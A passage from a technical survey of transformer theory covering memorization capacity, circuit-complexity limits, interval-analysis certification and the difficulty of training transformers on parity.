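With a vocabulary of two words and sequences of three tokens, there are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A yes-or-no function assigns one of two answers to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. With a vocabulary of 100 words and sequences of four tokens, there are 10⁸ inputs. This equals the number of grid cells in the running example, where each token is one of 100 points.

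Universality is trivial in this setting. The lookup stage of the first proof needs one entry per row, and the rounding stage is unnecessary because the inputs are already separate points. The permitted error ε is also unnecessary, because the output is a choice among tokens and that choice is exactly right once the network's numbers are close enough to the correct ones. The only remaining question is how large the network must be.

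| Vocabulary | Length | Rows in the table | Memory for one yes/no answer per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 1 byte |
| 100 | 4 | 10⁸ | 12.5 megabytes |
| 30,000 | 2 | 9 × 10⁸ | 113 megabytes |
| 30,000 | 3 | 2.7 × 10¹³ | 3.4 terabytes |
| 30,000 | 4 | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | 101,000 terabytes |

For a network to be able to represent every possible assignment of yes-or-no answers to a set of token sequences, its parameters must hold at least one bit per sequence. At 16 bits each, the 2.4 trillion parameters of Qwen3.8 hold 4.8 terabytes. That is enough for every three-token sequence from a 30,000-token vocabulary, but about 21,000 times too little for every four-token sequence.

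### Storing some of the rows

Almost all of those rows are nonsense sequences that no one will ever type. It is more useful to ask about memorization capacity, or how large a network must be to fit any labels on N particular sequences. VC dimension is a weaker notion because it requires this only for some set of N inputs, while memorization theorems cover every set whose tokens are far enough apart.

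*Provable Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kim, Kim and Mozafari, 2023) gave the first such theorem for transformers. Up to logarithmic factors, d + n + √(nN) parameters are enough to store a label for every token in N sequences of length n, where d is the token dimension. Each block has 312 parameters, and only the number of blocks grows.

The square root comes from packing many labels into one number, as the staircase in an earlier section did. Suppose attention has already given each of 16 tokens its own two-digit code. The network sorts the codes into four groups of four and stores two numbers per group. For the codes 31, 38, 42 and 47 with labels 1, 0, 0 and 1, these numbers are 31384247 and 1001. Given a token with code 42, the network finds the right group in at most four steps. It then reads the first number two digits at a time until it reaches 42, in third place, and reads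 the third label, which is 0. This takes about eight steps, compared with 16 for a plain lookup. With M codes in G groups, the number of steps is about G + M/G, which is smallest at G = √M. The running example has 4 × 10⁸ codes, so the number of steps falls from 4 × 10⁸ to about 40,000.

The network of Kajitsuka and Sato, whose √(nN) bound came up earlier, builds the codes with a single attention layer that only averages. They show that about √N parameters are enough if the network stores just one label per sequence, so sequence length hardly matters. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, labeling every token takes about 32 times as many parameters as labeling each sequence once.

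They also proved that storing one label per sequence takes at least on the order of √N parameters. Their proof uses sequences that repeat a single token. Attention scores make no difference for such sequences (see the section on positional encodings), so the known limit for ReLU networks applies. For one label per token, they proved that √(nN/log(nN)) parameters are necessary if the network uses hardmax. They left open whether fewer would suffice with softmax.

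### Bits per weight

As explained in the section on precision, a network that stores N yes/no labels in about √N parameters needs about √N bits per parameter. Kim and colleagues also calculated that if the weights have only B bits, a network of constant width needs a depth of about n + nN/B, so at a fixed precision the number of parameters is again proportional to the number of labels. For the 4 × 10⁸ labels of the running example, ignoring logarithmic factors, such a network could use 20,000 blocks with 20,000-bit weights or 25 million blocks with 16-bit weights. Alternatively, with about 100 layers and 100-bit weights, a width of about 40,000 is enough.

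Language models also have parameters in an embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for each token. Kajitsuka and Sato note that their bound then also depends on vocabulary size and may no longer be optimal.

### How much trained models store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training models on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. A token drawn from 1,024 equally likely ones carries ten bits. If the trained model gives the right token a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty is left, so the model holds nine bits about that token. They added this up over the dataset and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising.

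Storage in GPT-style models leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average over 16 model sizes only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Ordinary training therefore makes little use of the trade between precision and parameters that some theorems describe.

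*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels and got a lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter. The result depends on the task, how long training lasts and which parameters one counts.

The last of these matters for a result that at first looks much better than linear. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest network that could learn all of them. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the required width d grew only logarithmically, and they conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width.

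However, their networks also have an embedding vector for every entity, and the number of entities grew with the number of facts. At 49,920 facts, the width was 19, the attention and feed-forward layers had 4,617 parameters, and the embedding table had about 316,000. The facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, 4,617 parameters could hold at most 148,000 bits, so most of the information must be in the table. Counting every parameter, Basareh and colleagues found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more, which is again linear scaling.

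In a further experiment they kept 9,216 facts and changed the vocabulary. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table was much smaller and the network needed a width of 45. By their parameter formula, the first network stored about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8, so the second stored more of the information in its layers and less in the table, using a similar number of parameters per bit.

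We can use these rates to estimate how large a model would need to be to store the tables above. If each pair of words from a 30,000-word vocabulary had a random next word, the table would contain 1.3 × 10¹⁰ bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing it would take 3.7 billion parameters. A table for triples of words would take 110 trillion, 46 times as many as Qwen3.8 has, assuming the rate holds at that size. Real text isn't random, and models depend on that. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only 0.002 bits per token, so nearly everything it does well has to come from patterns that many texts share.

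### Fixing the network and letting the length grow

Memorization theorems fix the input length and let the network grow. In practice, the same trained network handles a prompt of ten tokens and one of 100,000. The table of inputs and outputs for each length is finite, but a single network must handle infinitely many lengths.

Researchers study this case by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that compute with zeros and ones. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. A yes/no problem is in the class TC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates whose depth stays the same for every input length n and whose size grows no faster than some power of n. AC⁰ is defined the same way, but without threshold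 gates.

Deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones is an example. For four bits, gates T₁ to T₄ check whether there are at least one, two, three and four ones, respectively. One more threshold gate checks whether at least three of the statements T₁, not T₂, T₃ and not T₄ are true, which happens exactly when the number of ones is odd. For 1,000 bits, this construction uses 1,000 gates in the first layer, but the circuit still has only two layers.

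Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers stay inside TC⁰ if the whole state of each token fits into c·log n bits, for some constant c. Their proof uses the finite table again. An attention score depends on two tokens, and two states of c·log n bits have only n²ᶜ possible combinations. A circuit of depth three can store the score for every combination, with one AND gate for each. The same trick handles the feed-forward layers, which see only a fixed number of such states at a time. What remains is the sum over all n tokens in an attention head, and threshold circuits can add n short numbers at a fixed depth. If a is the depth of the adding circuit, a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

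3 + (9 + 2a)·L,

which does not depend on n. They also showed that a simple program can print the circuit for each length. This matters because a family of circuits with no rule connecting one length to the next can solve problems that no program can, and one could not then compare it with ordinary algorithms.

If TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, then no such transformer can solve certain problems at every length. These include working out what follows from a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" and deciding whether a given grammar generates a given sentence.

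These results concern sufficiently long inputs and perfect accuracy, as Merrill and Sabharwal stress. For any fixed input length, a large enough lookup table can solve any task. The circuits in the proof are also far too large to limit a real model. Qwen3.8 has 8,192 numbers per token, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. An attention score depends on two tokens, so the table for a single score would have 2^262,144 entries.

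### An assumption that is still unproved

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, and Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, lists the question as open. The only strict separation it gives near the bottom of the complexity hierarchy is between AC⁰ and TC⁰, because AC⁰ circuits cannot compute majority. Because the TC⁰ question is open, most impossibility results for limited-precision transformers are conditional, though few complexity theorists expect the condition to fail.

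Transformers with hard attention that averages over ties cannot compute the permanent of a matrix, whatever the answer to the larger question. The permanent is a sum like the determinant but with a plus sign in front of every term. Allender proved in 1999 that no TC⁰ circuits can compute it if an especially simple program has to generate them, and these transformers fall into that restricted class.

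### Blank tokens and generated tokens

Lengthening the input gives a transformer more room to compute without adding parameters. The simplest way to do this is to append blank tokens, called padding. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that with a polynomial number of padding tokens, transformers with averaging hard attention can solve exactly the problems in uniform TC⁰, the version of TC⁰ whose circuits can be generated by a simple procedure. Earlier work had shown only that such transformers cannot solve problems outside this class.

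In simplified form, suppose the task is to decide whether any three of ten numbers add up to 100. There are 10³ = 1,000 ways to choose three positions, so the input gets 1,000 padding tokens. Each padding token uses its position to determine which three numbers to check, fetches them with attention and checks their sum. Another attention head averages the 1,000 answers, and an average above zero means some choice works. The construction reproduces threshold gates by comparing the average with one half, which decides whether most choices work. For 1,000 numbers, the same layers would need a billion padding tokens.

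Padding widens the computation but doesn't add layers. If the network also repeats a block of layers a number of times that grows like (log n)ᵏ, it can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class whose circuits can grow in depth at that rate. With k = 1, this includes deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph, a problem that researchers suspect lies outside TC⁰.

Generated tokens add more computational power because the model reads each one before it produces the next, so a later step can depend on the result of an earlier one. Suppose the input lists 1,000 shuffles of five cups. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so the model can write the current arrangement as a single token after each shuffle, then work out the next arrangement from that token and the next shuffle. Complexity theorists widely conjecture that no TC⁰ circuit can compute the final arrangement directly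 from the list.

Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that with T intermediate tokens, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can. The transformer generates the value of one gate at a time, looking back for the values that feed into it. The number of entries per token has to grow like log n, where n is the input length. In their experiments, generating intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on combining permutations and on two other tasks that seem to need serial work, especially for shallow networks.

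With fixed precision, a transformer that generates no tokens stays inside AC⁰ because it can't count reliably over long inputs, for the same reason that the running sums in the section on precision stop growing. Li, Liu and colleagues showed that it still stays inside AC⁰ when it generates a number of tokens proportional to log n, where n is the input length.

| Transformer with a fixed number of layers | Problems it can solve |
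|---|---|
| Fixed precision, with at most about log n generated tokens | Only problems in AC⁰ |
| Precision of order log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| The same, with polynomially many padding tokens | Exactly TC⁰ |
| The same, with padding and (log n)ᵏ repetitions of a block | Exactly TCᵏ |
| The same, with polynomially many generated tokens | Exactly P |

The last three rows are theorems about averaging hard attention. Whether training finds such uses of extra tokens is a separate question.

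### A limit that holds for real-valued weights

The circuit results depend on limited precision. Some papers have argued that a transformer with real-valued weights could solve any problem by packing the whole input into one number. The VC dimension bound of Dooley and colleagues rules this out for networks of a fixed size. The bound grows as n⁴, because attention computes about n² exponentials and the bound grows with the square of their number, while the set of all functions on n-bit strings has VC dimension 2ⁿ, the number of such strings.

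The same comparison works for a much smaller family, the symmetric functions, whose output depends only on how often each symbol occurs and not on the order. With six symbols and length n, there are (n + 5 choose 5) possible combinations of counts, which is 126 for n = 4 and about 97 million for n = 100. A symmetric function can assign yes or no to each combination independently, so the VC dimension of the family equals this number, which grows like n⁵/120. If the transformer's VC dimension is at most C·n⁴, the family's VC dimension is larger once n exceeds 120·C. At those lengths, there are symmetric functions over six symbols that the transformer can't compute with any real weights, even if the weights may change with the length of the input.

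The theorem does not identify any of these functions, and some may be ones that no program could compute either. Dooley and colleagues point out that a strong enough proof that a specific problem over a fixed alphabet is too hard would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity, which may be why the conditional results have not been made unconditional.

For five symbols or fewer, the counts grow no faster than n⁴, so the argument proves nothing. With two symbols, one fixed transformer can compute every symmetric function of a string if the positional encoding may depend on the function and the length, so the VC dimension can be at least proportional to n. If the true maximum were close to n rather than n⁴, a fixed transformer would already be unable to compute some symmetric functions over three symbols.

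Real-valued weights still let a transformer do some things that no program can. Dooley and colleagues describe a transformer that checks whether the share of ones in a string is below Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. No program can compute all the digits of that number, so none can make this check for every string, but a transformer can have the number as a weight.

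A network of fixed size can't read arbitrarily many digits of a real number. If an input contains a real number, no transformer can report its k-th binary digit once k grows faster than n⁴. The memorization networks of Kim and colleagues could read 20,000 digits from a weight only because they had thousands of layers.

The theorem does not cover rounding, which the floor network of Jiao and colleagues uses to read its table. Computers round every result, so a real transformer could in principle escape the limit in the same way. Dooley and colleagues think this unlikely, because people routinely convert trained models to a lower precision without a catastrophic loss of accuracy, and a model that relied on exactly how its numbers were rounded would fail after such a conversion.

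## Does a small error bound hold on every input, and can that be checked?

Most of the theorems that bound average error take the average over the volume of the cube. With a finite vocabulary, the sequences of a given length correspond to finitely many points in the cube, which have no volume. A network could therefore be badly wrong on every sentence and still have an arbitrarily small average error. A small bound on uniform error rules this out because it applies to every input.

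### How much an average can hide

Suppose the average error with p = 2 (the root-mean-square error) is ε, and the network is off by at least M on a fraction q of the inputs. Those inputs alone contribute at least qM² to the mean square error, which is ε² in total, so

q ≤ (ε/M)².

With p = 2 and ε = 0.1, the network may be off by 1 on 1% of inputs, by 10 on 0.01%, or by 1,000 on one input in 10⁸. With p = 1, it may be off by M on at most a fraction ε/M of inputs, so the same ε allows an error of 1 on 10% of them.

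In many dimensions, a region can be wide in every direction and still fill only 1% of the volume. In the running example, a cube with sides of 0.56 fills 1% of the domain, so the error may be 1 throughout a region that spans more than half the range of every input number. For the 784-pixel image, a cube that fills 1% of the domain has sides of 0.994.

A bound on the average error would also limit the largest error if the network could not change abruptly. Suppose the target and the network each change by at most 1 per unit of distance. An error of 1 at some point then stays above 0.5 within a distance of 0.25. In eight dimensions, that region takes up at least 0.25⁸ of the volume, so an average error below about 0.000008 rules out an error of 1 anywhere. With 784 inputs, the same argument requires an average error below about 10⁻⁴⁷². The constructions in the earlier proofs don't meet the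 limit on how fast the network changes, because they rely on steep ramps.

The fraction q is also a fraction of volume, not of the inputs a network receives in use. If real inputs are at most c times as dense as uniform ones in any region, the fraction of real inputs with a large error is at most c(ε/M)². When the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, no finite c exists. If the inputs change after someone has measured the average error, the new ones may fall mostly where the error is large.

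### Where the bad inputs are

The networks that round their inputs can fail on the steep ramps at the edges of the grid cells, because a sequence with a number on a ramp may get a code that matches no entry in the lookup table. A random input rarely lands on a ramp, but an adversary can easily move it there. With ten cells per side, every number is at most 0.05 from the nearest edge. For half of all eight-number inputs, changing one number by about 0.004 is enough to reach an edge. For half of all 784-pixel images, changing one pixel by about 0.00004 is enough.

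The approximation can also fail on sequences with repeated tokens, such as "the dog chased the cat". Without positional encoding, the network of Yun and colleagues outputs zero whenever two tokens fall in the same cell, at least before the last step restores softmax and ReLU. Such sequences become rarer as the cells shrink, but identical tokens always share a cell. The output for a sequence with a repeated token is therefore zero at every level of accuracy, even if the target there is 1. The positional encoding in the second theorem removes this problem, but not the one at the edges of the cells.

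A general target has no guaranteed error bound outside the domain. The functions x and |x| agree on [0,1], but at x = −1 they give −1 and 1, so a network could match either one perfectly on the domain and be off by 2 at x = −1. The equivariant theorem of Yun and colleagues does cover every input, but only because it assumes that the target is zero outside a bounded region. Their network replaces each out-of-range number with a large negative marker, −10⁸ in the running example, and outputs zero for the whole sequence.

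### What uniform error costs

Several transformer theorems bound the largest error. Park and colleagues credit Alberti and colleagues with a universality theorem of this kind in 2023, but it does not specify how large the transformer must be. Liu and colleagues use a single attention layer, and Shi and Liao use soft cells. Both constructions need a key or a token for every cell, and both depart from the standard transformer block. Havrilla and Liao replace softmax with a ReLU, and their guarantee holds only for inputs on the manifold.

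In *Approximation Bounds*, Jiao and colleagues keep the standard block but need the shifted copies described earlier, which raise the token dimension from 2 to 65,610 for eight input numbers. For the 784-pixel image, the network would need about 10³⁷⁴ copies.

Even a uniform bound does not guarantee that every decision is correct. Suppose the target is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and a filter blocks any request the network scores above 0.5. A continuous target must also take values in between. With a uniform error of 0.1, the filter agrees with the target wherever the target is below 0.4 or above 0.6, but it may block or allow requests between those values. With an average error of 0.1 (p = 2), it may be wrong on up to 4% of inputs even if the target is almost always exactly 0 or 1.

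These theorems also prove only that a good network exists. Whether a particular network's error is small on every input still has to be checked, and testing can't settle that. There are about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, so a network that takes eight of them has about 4 × 10⁷⁴ possible inputs. If three million random tests find no failure, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one input in a million fails, but an adversary does not choose inputs at random.

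### Checking a whole box of inputs at once

Interval analysis replaces each input number with a range and calculates a range for every value the network computes. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], the negative of [a, b] is [−b, −a], and a ReLU maps [a, b] to [max(a, 0), max(b, 0)]. The final range contains every output the network can produce on the box of inputs defined by the starting ranges. If a classifier's ranges guarantee that one label has the highest score throughout the box, no change within the box can alter the label. The calculation takes only a little more work than running the network twice.

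The drawback is that the range may be much too wide. For x − x with x between 0 and 1, the rules give [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0, because they treat the two copies of x as unrelated. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore get different results:

A(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

B(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x)

A and B both equal 1 for x below 0, fall in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stay there. For x between −1 and 2, interval analysis gives the exact range [0, 1] for A but [−1, 2] for B. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses a similar pair to show that ordinary universality does not guarantee a network that interval analysis can check.

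They then prove that for every continuous target on a compact domain and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which interval analysis gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the target's minimum and maximum on every box. A single input is a box of zero size, so the network's uniform error is also at most δ.

### How the checkable network works, and its size

A network that stores one output per grid cell fails this test badly. For example, the ten-piece approximation of x²/2 can be built by adding up one bump per piece, each with the height of its step. When x can be anywhere in [0,1], interval analysis bounds each bump separately. Any bump could be on, so the upper bound is the sum of all ten heights, 1.425, while the network's largest output is 0.405. With 10⁸ cells, the calculated range could be as wide as 10⁸.

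Baader and colleagues avoid this by cutting the target horizontally into slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a small network outputs 1 where the target is above the slice and 0 where it is below. The network clips its output at 1, so each slice adds at most δ/2 to the calculated range, however many bumps it contains. For slices well below the target's minimum on a box, the calculated output must be exactly 1, which requires a single bump that covers the whole box. Two neighboring bumps are not enough, because interval analysis does not account for one being on whenever the other is off. The construction therefore uses bumps for boxes of many sizes, not only for single cells.

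They leave the size of the network open, but we can count the bumps in the running example with δ = 0.1. The target may change by at most 0.05 within a cell, so the grid has 20 cells per side, and about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ boxes have their corners on the grid. The target can need 20 slices, and each bump takes 77 ReLUs, so the network can need about 6 × 10²¹ ReLUs in total. The number of boxes grows roughly as the square of the number of cells, which doubles the exponent from d₀/α to 2d₀/α. Many of these bumps may be unnecessary, since a large bump can replace smaller ones inside it.

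*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang et al., 2020) extends the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions. Its bump function for eight inputs uses 34 ReLUs instead of 77, but the whole network still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, and rounding breaks at least one of their parts. Baader and colleagues compute the smaller of two numbers as

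½[ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)].

For x = 1 and y = 0.001 in bfloat16, both x + y and x − y round to 1, so a formula that relies on the difference between them can return 0 instead of 0.001. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a universal approximation theorem for networks that round. It is stronger than the earlier theorems in one respect. For any target, even a discontinuous one, there is a network whose calculated output range exactly matches the range of the target, rounded to the number format, on every box of inputs between −1 and 1. With real numbers, this is impossible even for some simple continuous targets.

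An exact match is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs. But in the worst case the network must be enormous. Networks that can represent every yes/no function of eight 32-bit numbers need one bit of weights for each possible input, or at least 4 × 10⁷⁴ bits.

In practice, networks with this kind of guarantee are much less accurate than others. On the CIFAR-10 image set, Baader and colleagues cite an accuracy above 95% for ordinary networks. The best certified network classified 49.49% of images correctly, and 32.04% of images also had a proof that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel would alter the label. By 2025, according to Hwang and colleagues, ordinary networks exceeded 99% and provably robust ones remained under 63%. The theorems show that the gap does not come from a limit on what networks of unlimited size can express. Baader and colleagues point out that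 a failure to find an accurate, checkable network means that the network was too small or that training did not succeed.

### Does any of this cover attention?

The three certification theorems cover networks that add numbers, multiply them by fixed weights and apply an activation function to one number at a time. Attention also multiplies computed numbers by each other, both when it forms scores and when it weights the values. The theorems therefore do not show that there is a transformer that both approximates a target and passes the interval check.

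The known transformer constructions fail a check by interval analysis. The first proof rounds t to 0.7 by adding 0.7 − t to it. If t lies between 0.7 and 0.79, interval analysis puts the added number between −0.09 and 0 and the sum between 0.61 and 0.79. The true result is exactly 0.7, but the calculated range is twice as wide as the range of t. Residual connections cause this problem wherever a layer has to erase a token's previous value.

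Interval analysis also loses precision at the softmax. Suppose 1,000 tokens all have the value 1 and their scores lie between 0 and 1. The attention weights add up to one, so the head always returns 1. But interval analysis that bounds each weight separately and then adds the bounds gives an output range of about 0.37 to 2.71. A more careful analysis could use the fact that the weights add up to one, but it would take more computation.

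### How hard it is to find a network's range

Wang and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can convert every accurate network into one that interval analysis can check. They studied the problem of finding a given network's smallest and largest outputs to within δ, when inputs and outputs lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, the problem is trivial, because 1/2 is always a close enough estimate of both. For any smaller δ, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. It is also coNP-hard, so the same method would give a fast way to solve problems such as deciding whether a logical formula is always true.

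The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and activation functions that approximate step functions compute "and" and "or". If some assignment makes the formula true, the network's largest output is above 1/2 + δ. If none does, the output never exceeds 1/2 − δ. Estimating the largest output to within δ therefore shows whether the formula has a solution. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ assignments, and only one of them may make it true.

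Interval analysis is fast, so if someone could quickly turn any network into an equivalent one with tight ranges, running interval analysis on the result would solve these problems quickly. The network in the certification theorems exists, but no algorithm can build it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

### Compact transformers are hard to check

Wang and colleagues' result concerns networks without attention and inputs of fixed size. Checking can be much harder for transformers that read strings of any length, because of how much a small transformer can describe. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers that answer yes or no to a string of symbols. Each attention head copies from the position with the highest score and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost one. The paper measures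 a transformer's size by the number of bits needed to write it down.

Their proof relies on counting. Consider strings like

0000a#0001b#0010a#…#1111b#

in which a four-digit binary counter goes up by one in each block. At each # sign, attention looks back to the previous # and checks that the counter has increased by one. The shortest string that passes has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 in all. With a 20-digit counter, it has about 23 million symbols, but the network needs only a few more parts for each extra digit.

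Repeating the count many times produces the rows of a table. Attention can find the most recent block with the same counter value, which is the cell directly above, and check that the current block fits with it. Each row can then hold the memory of a simple computer at one step, and the checks confirm that it computed correctly. Bergsträßer and colleagues have this computer count through every number with 2ⁿ binary digits. A transformer whose size grows only as a power of n accepts a record of the full count, and the shortest record has at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for n = 10 it is about 10³⁰⁸.

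A finite automaton reads a string from left to right and keeps track of one of a fixed number of states. If it accepts any string, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, because a longer run visits some state twice and can skip the part in between. It therefore needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) states for this task, which makes it doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. A recurrent network with b bits of memory has at most 2^b states, so b must be at least 2ⁿ, which is about a trillion bits at n = 40. Transformers can therefore be exponentially more compact than recurrent networks.

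The same compactness makes transformers hard to check. The shortest string to which a transformer answers yes may have billions of rows, so testing short strings may not reveal whether it ever answers yes. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding this is EXPSPACE-complete, as is deciding whether two transformers always give the same answer. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the input, here the network, and "complete" means that a problem in the class is as hard as any other in it. No method that is always correct can work with memory that grows only as a power of the network's size, and this result does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Both questions can be answered quickly for deterministic finite automata.

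### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A result of this kind rules out a single method that works on every network within those limits, but it does not show that any particular network is hard to check. Deciding whether a logical formula has a solution is also hard in the worst case, yet programs routinely do it for very large formulas from engineering. A method may also avoid the theorem by sometimes giving no answer, as interval analysis does when its range is too wide.

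The hard cases also depend on strings of unlimited length. At n = 5, the shortest accepted string has billions of rows, far beyond a limit of, say, a million tokens. Under such a limit, running the network once is enough to confirm that it accepts a given string. This puts the question of whether it accepts any string in NP, which makes the question provably easier than EXPSPACE-complete problems, but no known method answers it quickly in every case.

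The difficulty of checking also depends on how attention works. The table of rows relies on finding the most recent matching block. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and breaks ties in favor of the leftmost, Bergsträßer and colleagues place the problem of deciding whether the network accepts any input in NEXP, a class inside EXPSPACE that researchers believe is smaller. They leave the compactness of softmax transformers with fixed precision for later work, and cite a 2026 result by Sälzer and colleagues that, with unlimited precision, no algorithm can answer such questions for every softmax transformer.

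They suggest looking for types of transformer that can't hold large counters and so might be easier to check. It is unknown whether ordinary training ever produces such counters, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions.

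## Does training find the networks the theorems describe?

The theorems prove that certain networks exist, but training has to find them. A trained network can miss its target for three reasons, and its distance from the target is at most the sum of three parts:

approximation error = distance from the target to the best network of that size

estimation error = distance from the best network to the network that fits the data best

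optimization error = distance from the network that fits the data best to the network that training returns

The staircase for x²/2 can go wrong in all three ways. Ten steps placed as well as possible leave an approximation error of 0.025, and this is the only kind of error that size bounds limit. If every training example lies between 0 and 0.5, a staircase that stays flat from 0.5 onward fits the data as well as any other, but it is off by almost 0.4 at x = 1. Even with examples everywhere, the gradient gives no information about where to move the steps, so training may leave them where the random starting weights put them.

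### Theorems that assume a perfect fit

Regression theorems add the estimation error. Lai and Sun take N noisy examples and define the fitted network as the one with the smallest mean squared error on them, among all transformers of a chosen size. Without constants and logarithms, its mean squared error against the true target is at most about

ε² + W/N,

where ε is the approximation error and W is the number of parameters. Because ε falls as W^(−α/d₀), a larger network lowers ε² but raises W/N. The two terms are equal when W = N^(d₀/(2α+d₀)), which is N^0.8 in the running example. With 10¹⁰ examples, a million parameters give 0.032 + 0.0001, 10⁸ parameters give 0.01 + 0.01, and 10⁹ parameters give 0.006 + 0.1. The best size is therefore about one parameter per 100 examples. Up to logarithms, no method of any kind can guarantee a faster rate for this class of targets.

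The theorem gives no method for finding the fitted network. The search covers weights as large as 10⁵⁰ and every choice of which matrix entries are nonzero, since W counts only the nonzero ones. Gradient descent may never reach the smallest loss. If it doesn't, the bound must also include the gap between the loss it reaches and the smallest loss, which the theorem does not limit.

### Constructed and trained networks

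The networks in the proofs are also very different from those that training produces. The network of He and colleagues is almost entirely a lookup table, and only one of its attention layers has any effect. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that pretrained language models of many sizes contain induction heads. In an induction head, two attention layers together find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, so a network with one active attention layer cannot contain one.

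The weights also differ, because the proofs store far more information in the digits of each weight than the few bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured in trained models.

Gradient descent would also struggle to position the rounding ramps, because only training examples that land on a ramp produce a gradient for its position. In Lai and Sun's construction for average error with p = 1, a ramp in the running example takes up about 10⁻⁵⁹ of a cell's width, ignoring constants, so in practice no training example would land on one.

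### Parity

Experiments can isolate the optimization error by training on a function that we know a small network can compute. The standard choice is parity, whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. Ignoring layer normalization, one transformer block can compute the parity of eight bits. An attention head with equal scores returns the fraction of ones, and a feed-forward layer with one ReLU per bit maps that fraction to 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd.

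Altabaa and colleagues trained transformers with four layers, four heads and width 256 on parity, and the networks failed to learn it even for eight-bit strings. With 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs, while guessing gives 50%. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the training set held about 256 copies of each. The data therefore determined the function completely, and the network was large enough to compute it, so the failure came from optimization. The experiment tested only one training recipe, and others might succeed.

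*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a string's sensitivity, the number of its bits that would change the answer if flipped. For parity, every string of n bits has sensitivity n. For majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are ones, most strings have sensitivity 0, because flipping one bit rarely changes the answer. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely has strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large length. The weight settings that compute parity at all lengths therefore have zero volume, and random initialization will almost surely miss them.

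The theorem does not explain the failure at eight bits. For a network with L layers of width d, it guarantees at least n^((d−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity 0. With four layers of width 256, this exceeds the total number of n-bit strings until n reaches 207, so the guarantee cannot hold for shorter inputs. Also, at any single length, a network that computes parity with some margin still does so after a small enough change in its weights, so the set of weights that compute parity has positive volume.

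For long enough inputs, the theorem also rules out the function that returns the first bit. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn this function on strings of 100 bits. The same networks learned majority but failed on parity. The theorem concerns random weights. The claim that the bias persists after training has not been proved, and rests on these experiments and an analogy with Bayesian inference.

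### Extra tokens and extra labels

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) tests whether blank tokens help a network learn parity. London and Kanade trained transformers with two layers and four heads on strings of 20 to 300 bits. One version used a causal mask, which prevents each token from attending to later ones. Another had no mask, and a third had the mask and one blank token per bit. When trained only on the final answer, no version beat chance at any length.

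They then added labels for intermediate steps. For the string 1011, the labels on the four blank tokens were 1, 1, 1 and 0, the outputs of the threshold gates in the parity circuit from the section on discrete inputs. The version without a mask got the same labels. In a causal network without blank tokens, only the last token attends to the whole string, so the labels there were the parities of the string up to each token, which are 1, 1, 0 and 1.

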